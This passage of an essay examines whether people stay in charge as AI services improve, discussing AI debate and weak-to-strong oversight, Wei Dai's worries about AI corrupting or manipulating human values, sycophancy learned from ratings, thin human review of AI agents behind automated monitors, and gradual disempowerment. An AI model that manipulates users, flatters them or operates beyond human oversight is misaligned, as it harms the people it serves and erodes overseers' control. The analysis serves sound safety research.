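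Some researchers have tried AI judges in place of people. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that people who had read a debate about COVID-19 claims judged the claims correctly 70.1% of the time, while AI judges that imitated particular kinds of people did so 78.5% of the time. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised one model's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Another model's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this could be due to chance.

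In all these experiments the researchers knew the right answers, so they could tell which kinds of help worked, but nobody has an answer key for page 212. The difficulty is also likely to grow. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes an earlier study of four games in which a weaker system oversees a stronger one. Debate worked best for a given gap in ability, but every method worked less well as the stronger system improved.

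However, people can often test what a proposal produces even when they don't understand it. A city can drive loaded lorries over a new bridge even if no one on the council could have designed it. The regulator could let 500 people use the bereavement service for a year and count how often they see their friends. Testing is probably the best answer to the problem of judging expert work, but it brings back the earlier difficulties, since the regulator has to wait for the effects and know what to count.

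### Judgment outside familiar situations

In late 2018 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, described two problems that could arise even if AI systems sincerely tried to help people. One is that the systems might accidentally corrupt people's values.

Dai began with a well-known weakness of machine learning. An image classifier trained on ordinary photographs may label an unusual one more or less at random. Someone can also alter a picture slightly to make the classifier confidently mislabel it, and researchers call such a picture an adversarial example. Dai saw no reason to think human judgments of value were any different. People formed them in a fairly narrow range of situations, and AI could move people out of that range very quickly.

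Ruth learned what loyalty to her husband meant in a world where the dead didn't answer. Switching off the imitation of him may feel like a betrayal, and so may keeping it. Both feelings could be sincere, and she has no experience that would help her decide which to trust.

AI could cause this kind of trouble by giving people power faster than their moral understanding develops, or by creating options that some part of them can't resist. A system that tries to find what people want most may in effect be searching for flaws in their judgment, much as OpenAI's training on user ratings seems to have found people's weakness for flattery. Dai also worried that an AI asked for help with a moral question might, without trying to deceive, produce an argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive.

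The other problem is deliberate manipulation. The company could have the imitation tell Ruth that her husband would have wanted her to keep the subscription. Dai thought manipulating someone would be easier here than protecting them. The company can check whether its message worked by looking at whether Ruth renews. A system that protects Ruth has no such simple test for distinguishing manipulation from useful information and honest argument. She could refuse to listen to anyone, but then she would lose the friends who help her think.

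Drexler shares much of this second worry. He expects AI to allow deception on a vastly larger scale, in pursuit of profit and power, and he thinks effective countermeasures will probably also need to use AI to influence large audiences. That may be true, but it makes the defence hard, because a campaign that uses AI to influence millions of people for their own good may look to them very much like the deception it is meant to counter.

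One reader asked Dai how a person's values could be mistaken if those values are the standard. A plausible answer is that people can compare what they think now with what they would think after more time, more information and discussion with people who wish them well. Dai thought it plausible that careful reasoning under such conditions would lead to the right judgments, though perhaps only for a small minority of people, and with many errors along the way.

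Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought the comparison with image classifiers was weaker than it looked, because people can notice that a situation is strange and stop to reason about it. Dai agreed that intuition and reasoning check each other, and that people feel confused when the two disagree. But both can fail together, as when people reason their way to a conclusion they already want. Cults have overcome this safeguard using only human persuaders.

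Another reader trusted instinct more than reasoning, since instinct stops people whose grand theory of society implies that they should kill people. Dai replied with a case that instinct seems unable to handle. Suppose a computer game accidentally evolves creatures that appear to be sentient. The player must decide whether it is acceptable to shut the game down, whether saving it first helps if nobody ever plans to resume it, and whether it matters if identical creatures are running on other computers. Leaving the game on forever isn't clearly safe either, because the computing power might do more good elsewhere.

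Loading human values into a single AGI agent wouldn't solve this, since people have no settled view on such questions. Delay seems a better response, and Collingridge's advice to keep options open applies to values as well as effects. But the advice works less well here than it does for car exhaust, because someone who tries the bereavement service for a year will judge it with feelings that the imitation has helped to form. Ruth might sincerely report that she no longer misses her friends, and the regulator would have to decide whether that was a good result or a sign of harm.

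### Services that warn about blind spots

When Drexler's report appeared in 2019, Dai objected that it presented the main remaining problem as what people would choose to do with AI. Dai preferred to ask how to design people and AI systems together to minimise the total risk. Otherwise, developers might conclude that they only supply services and that someone else should worry about how people use them. According to Dai, Drexler had privately called the two problems critically important, but the report gave only three short paragraphs to such weaknesses in people.

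This is a fair objection to the division of work. The company that sells the bereavement service chooses how quickly to expand, whether the imitation asks Ruth to renew, and how easily she can leave. Those choices affect how well she can judge the service, so her judgment isn't fully independent of it.

Shah was more hopeful. In a world of AI services, safety already depends on services that test, monitor and criticise other services. He thought it would be fairly easy to add services that warn people about how disruptive a technology might be, where human values are unsettled, whether a plan closes off later options, and their own blind spots.

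Dai asked how anyone would build services that warn of dangerous new technologies. A narrow system would have few past cases to learn from and could easily miss what was different about the next technology. A general-purpose reasoner might manage it, but by the time one existed, AI would probably have created many of the dangerous technologies already, and it could replace many of the narrow services in Drexler's model. Dai also didn't see how people would know whether to trust the warnings, unless the service was a thin layer on top of a general AI that was already trustworthy.

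Shah admitted that he couldn't say how to build such protective services. He was relying on the general trend of AI managing more complex tasks by combining services that perform simpler ones. Dai answered that the protective services might be among the most complex, and so among the last to arrive, and that until then it would be hard to keep people from using the simpler services for other things.

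General models have since settled much of the argument about feasibility in Shah's favour. Anyone can now ask a model to list the ways a bereavement service might change people's lives, or the irreversible steps in a plan. The model doesn't need a record of earlier bereavement services, because it can draw on what people have written about grief, addiction and loneliness. The best AI forecasters are likewise general language models with some extra tools and data. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) writes that a year earlier he thought such models might be the wrong tool for forecasting, but he now considers them close to the best human forecasters.

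Dai's worry about timing has held up better. The same kind of model that makes the bereavement service possible can also warn about it, so the warning and the danger arrive at about the same time. Builders of warning services can get somewhat ahead by adding tools. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* cites an estimate that such additions put AI forecasters about nine months ahead of the plain models, and several people in the field think that is too low. A lead of that size could help if the company waits for the warning before it starts selling, but it doesn't help people who are already using the service.

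Trust has changed least. People can check a forecaster's record against events. Developers can even test an AI forecaster by giving it only the information available at some past date, then use the results to improve it. This can build trust in a prediction that users will see their friends less often, but not in a warning that Ruth is losing sight of what matters to her, because no later event will make everyone agree on whether the warning was true. If the same model also runs the imitation, it may share whatever blind spot the warning was supposed to cover.

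That suggests relying on such services mainly for warnings that people can act on without accepting the AI's view of what is good. A warning that a step is hard to reverse, or that thoughtful people disagree about it, gives the regulator a reason to expand the service slowly and Ruth a reason to talk to a friend before she decides.

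## Whether people keep making the decisions as services improve

All of this assumes that the regulator still decides whether the bereavement service may expand, and that Ruth still decides whether to use it. According to premise 4, people will keep such roles as the services improve. But as an AI system's decisions improve, a person seems to add less by checking them, which gives people a reason to stop.

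### Fast actions and slow plans

In section 27 of the 2019 report, Drexler defends something close to premise 4. He accepts that competition will push people to hand over some decisions, because anyone who refuses to use a faster and better decision-maker may lose to someone who uses one. He expects this for what he calls tactical actions, such as launching a defensive missile or trading shares within a fraction of a second.

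Strategic plans guide actions over months or years, so the quality of a strategic decision matters more than its speed. A plan can also include very fast responses that people approved in advance. Drexler cites US nuclear strategy, which planners have revised over decades and which provides for an overwhelming counterstrike at short notice. Similarly, the directors of a power company could spend a winter deciding which districts should lose electricity first in an emergency, and an AI service could carry out their decision in milliseconds.

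Drexler argues that better AI judgment need not displace human decision-makers. A system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options for people to choose from. If time is short, they can scan the options and make "a quick, gut choice". He thinks events will rarely call for a completely new strategy faster than people can choose one. As people handed over decisions at increasingly high levels, the risks would therefore grow and the benefits would shrink, and he expects senior people to keep their authority "unless forcibly dislodged".

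This is a good reason to doubt that speed alone will push people out of strategic decisions. But as Drexler says, the point about growing risks applies only while people lack high confidence that AI systems will consistently choose as they would wish. Good services will tend to raise that confidence, whether or not it is warranted. If the directors have accepted the first option 200 times and never regretted it, they have little reason to read the others. A gut choice also brings few of their values into the decision. The directors might notice that a plan cuts off a hospital, but probably not that it cuts off people who use ventilators at home.

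The argument also covers only senior people, but premise 4 has to cover patients, nurses and roads managers too. A hospital's chief executive could keep full authority over strategy while AI services took over every decision in which a nurse might once have objected.

### A chief executive who adds nothing

Even senior people may be less secure than Drexler expects. He allows that they could lose their authority if more powerful people stopped trusting them, and in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo describes how this might become routine. If one AI system gives a chief executive strategic advice that she can't improve on, and another carries it out, Ngo sees no reason for the company to keep a chief executive. He expects the services to merge into one system that makes decisions and acts on them, perhaps with an unbounded goal such as "maximise shareholder value". He reports that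 Drexler agrees this is dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

Suppose the board reviews 100 of the chief executive's decisions. She followed the AI's first choice in 80 and overruled it in 20. Four of those 20 earned more than the AI's choice would have, and ten earned less because she misjudged the market. In the other six she gave up profit on purpose, for instance by keeping a small town's only factory open. By the board's figures, she was wrong 16 times out of 20. Under premise 2, people are expected to make judgments like the six deliberate sacrifices, but a board that looks only at profit can't distinguish these from mistakes.

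The board might keep her anyway. Many countries require companies to have human directors, and somebody has to answer to the courts and the press when things go wrong. But she could meet both requirements by signing whatever the AI recommends, without making the decisions herself. If the board does remove her, the company loses one source of values but not all of them, because the board members are still people and still choose the company's goal.

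### What AI companies still leave to people

Companies that build the leading models are a good place to look for early signs of whether people keep making the decisions, because their staff use AI heavily and compete hard. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that such companies publish how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee their AI agents, and how they divide their computing power.

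Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* explains that "leads" means the AI can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90% of the work, AI either leads or does large parts of a task under close human direction. Anthropic found no area in which Claude works fully autonomously, which would mean identifying a problem, deciding what to do about it, and deploying the solution without human involvement.

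However, people review little of the agents' work. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks every action beforehand and blocks about one in 47,000. A second system reviews the work afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review. People see about 50 of those, or one in 2,000.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, the rate at which its agents completed research tasks on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026) notes that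 some of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers choose to delegate.

The evidence so far fits Drexler's forecast quite well. OpenAI wrote in September that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems", according to Fortune (2026). The researchers who handled the first stage of training for GPT-6 Astra, released that month, credited all its central ideas to people. By GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said an idea of their own worked well only after Codex suggested a change. According to Infobae, another researcher had no confidence that people would stay ahead in generating ideas for much longer, though others thought agents still lacked taste in research.

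OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. The question was hypothetical, but the answer suggests how leaders could keep their authority while their teams shrink. If a team of ten made that trade, its leader would still decide whether to deploy a model, but would have four fewer colleagues who might object.

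### When institutions stop needing people

Ngo's board and shareholders would still control the company. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people in general could lose control of their institutions even if no AI system seeks power and each one follows its instructions.

They first observe that economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, though nothing guarantees this. People keep institutions in line partly through deliberate acts such as voting and boycotts. Institutions also have reasons to look after people even when nobody asks them to, because they depend on people's work and cooperation. For example, a government that wants a strong economy needs educated workers, so it pays for schools even if its ministers have no interest in education.

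Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than elections, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it. Their closest example is the rentier state, which gets most of its income from sources such as oil instead of from taxing its citizens. Such a government needs its citizens' cooperation less and can use the money to keep the elite and the army loyal.

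AI could put every government in that position. Companies that insist on close human oversight would lose business to those that don't. Wages, which have made up about 60% of US national income for over a century, would shrink, so people would have less money to influence what companies produce. Governments would collect taxes from AI companies. They could also automate the police and the army, which are now made up of people who might refuse an order to fire on a crowd. People might fall behind even before AI could do their jobs, because they would have little reason to spend ten years learning a skill that a machine is about to acquire.

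Kulveit and colleagues doubt that institutions could correct each other. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. The income deals with poverty, but it makes people dependent on a government that no longer depends on them. The companies can also spend some of their growing wealth lobbying against the tax. In the worst case, people could not secure even land and food.

The step from independence to neglect is the least certain. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it is still one of the world's most democratic countries after earning enormous sums from it. This suggests that good institutions can outlast one of the reasons for having them. But Norway still needs its teachers, soldiers and taxpayers, so it doesn't show what happens when a state needs none of them.

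### Owners, officials and truthful advice

Tom Davidson, who also studies the risks of advanced AI, agrees that most people could lose power this way but doubts that everyone would. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he points out that when wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. AI systems could invest the money for them. If AI systems earned wages, governments could tax those wages heavily.

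Presidents and company heads would also keep their formal powers. If developers know how to make AI trustworthy, these leaders could ask a truthful adviser whether they were about to lose control, and they would have strong reason to act on the answer. Davidson thinks that a few dozen people running a few countries and companies could probably agree to stop a race that would ruin them all. He guesses that everyone losing power despite trustworthy AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

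He also asks how strong the competitive pressure is. Suppose two companies start out the same size. One keeps people involved in its decisions and grows by 5% a year, while the other removes them and grows by 7%. After 20 years, the first company still accounts for 41% of their combined size. If the second grows by 15% a year instead, the first company's share falls to 14%. Companies and countries could probably keep relying on human judgment with the smaller gap in growth but not with the larger one, and nobody knows which is closer to the truth.

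In the discussion below the post, Kulveit replied that owning shares protects people only if the state enforces property rights, and that taxing AI helps them only if the state wants to share the proceeds. Both remedies therefore demand more of the state just as it needs its citizens less. Another participant added that someone who loses their savings can still earn wages, while a pensioner who loses their pension may starve. If nobody earned wages, everyone would be in the pensioner's position.

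Kulveit also doubts that people with formal power will keep actual control. British officials still collect customs duties in the King's name, but the King has almost no say in what they collect or how the government spends it. Kulveit thinks that people nominally in charge of a large organisation often serve it more than they control it. If a government's AI systems serve the state as an institution, ministers may end up approving whatever the systems produce. If the systems serve the president personally, the country becomes a dictatorship, which Kulveit expects both citizens and the state to resist.

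The King is an awkward example for Kulveit, because English monarchs noticed they were losing power. Another reader pointed out that Charles I fought Parliament and was executed. Davidson similarly asked why ministers wouldn't see the change coming and give the AI different goals.

Davidson himself gives the best answer when he tries to make the strongest case for the other side. Leaders may not want truthful advice. Companies may sell AI that flatters its users, and governments may prefer AI that justifies the ways they already compete. Anyone who warned of the danger would seem to be attacking them. Davidson found this argument more convincing than he had expected, but still thought the outcome unlikely. The first step is believable, since people in several experiments preferred flattering models and even called them objective. It is harder to believe that every leader with much to lose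 would make the same mistake for decades.

### Few principals or none

If Kulveit and colleagues are right, humans would eventually be the services' principals only in name, and premise 4 would be false. If Davidson is right, premise 4 would still be true of a small group, but the argument for AI services relied on a large group.

In the cancer example, patients, physicians and citizens' groups each contributed something that the funders didn't know or didn't want. Suppose instead that 40 owners and officials direct all the services. They don't know whether a particular patient would accept nausea for three more months of life, but they could let patients decide, and probably would, since they would lose little by it. They have less reason to consult people whose interests conflict with their own. If a mine they own is going to drain a town's aquifer, and the townspeople have no labour to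 withhold and no votes that matter, the owners can ignore their objections. Wealth already gives some people far more influence than others, but today the rich still need other people's labour. Forty people in similar positions are also likely to share blind spots.

Davidson also suggests that handing decisions to AI might be good for everyone. People are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and he thinks refusing to hand control to a trustworthy AI could be a grave mistake. He may be right, but this would replace Drexler's argument instead of supporting it. A system that people can trust to decide without them must already contain the values that people were supposed to supply, so developers would still have had to solve value loading.

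### Losing the ability to decide

People can also keep making a decision but lose the ability to make it well. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how short-sighted government could cause this. AI systems that choose what people see tend to promote whatever holds attention, so governments respond to visible crises and neglect slow problems. Each crisis takes staff and money from the offices that do long-term planning. Analysts leave because their work is constantly interrupted, and eventually nobody in the government can judge a long-term plan. Meanwhile, AI systems keep applying values that people gave them years earlier, which officials no longer have the expertise to challenge.

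In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity falls below the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years. Common remedies, such as procedures for contesting AI decisions, delay this to between 25 and 35 years but don't prevent it. These results come from a model of a hypothetical future and depend heavily on how quickly skills decay and whether anything restores them.

A much simpler model shows why that matters. Suppose a finance ministry starts with 100 units of ability to judge a budget without AI, loses 5% of what it has each year, and can't recover once it falls below 50. It falls below 50 in the 14th year. A remedy that slows the loss to 3% a year delays this until the 23rd year, much as in Sahoo's results. But if the loss stays at 5% and officials regain three units a year through regular practice, their ability levels off at 60, above the point of no recovery.

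Sahoo recommends something like this. Some important decisions would require human deliberation even when AI could make them better, because people lose the ability to deliberate if they don't use it. Long-term planning offices would have budgets that were protected even in a crisis. Both measures accept some inefficiency, so a government under pressure from rivals would be tempted to drop them. They would also help only if people actually deliberated. A ministry that spent each March approving an AI's budget, the way many users approve their agents' actions, would get very little practice at deliberating.

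### One company's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the company would postpone the first stage of training for its next model from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January. Amodei said the company wanted time to improve its security and the alignment of its models, and that no particular incident had prompted the delay.

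This is a strategic decision of the kind Drexler had in mind. People had time to consider it, and they chose to give up some speed for safety. The company's shares still rose 15.9% that day, though index funds also had to buy them then, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post. The post objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the original date or judge when the safety work is finished. Its author still believes the company postponed something, because the prospectus for its share sale had already mentioned a delay, and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

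The decision may do little to slow the wider race, because Anthropic's rivals can keep working in the meantime. Amodei says American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Competition can greatly shrink the effect of a delay. Suppose three companies would reach some dangerous capability in 300, 310 and 340 days. If only the first waits 42 days, the second gets there on day 310, so the world gains only ten days. If only the second or third waits, the world gains nothing. The world gains the full 42 days only if all three wait.

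The delay may still be worthwhile. Better security makes it harder to steal a model whatever the rivals do, and a safer model is an improvement even if it arrives no later. But waiting now means giving up more progress. The evaluation organisation METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. On that measure, a six-week delay now forgoes as much progress as a delay of about 12 weeks did a year earlier. A chief executive can therefore find each cautious decision harder to justify to shareholders, even with just as much authority as before.

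Anthropic hopes other companies will follow its example. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, objects that a company that races to set an example also encourages the others to race. Amodei wants Congress to make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days, which would give the decision to people with authority over all the American companies. That wait is shorter than the six to 12 months that Amodei gives as the usual upper limit of the American lead over China, but the lead could shrink if every new model brought another wait.
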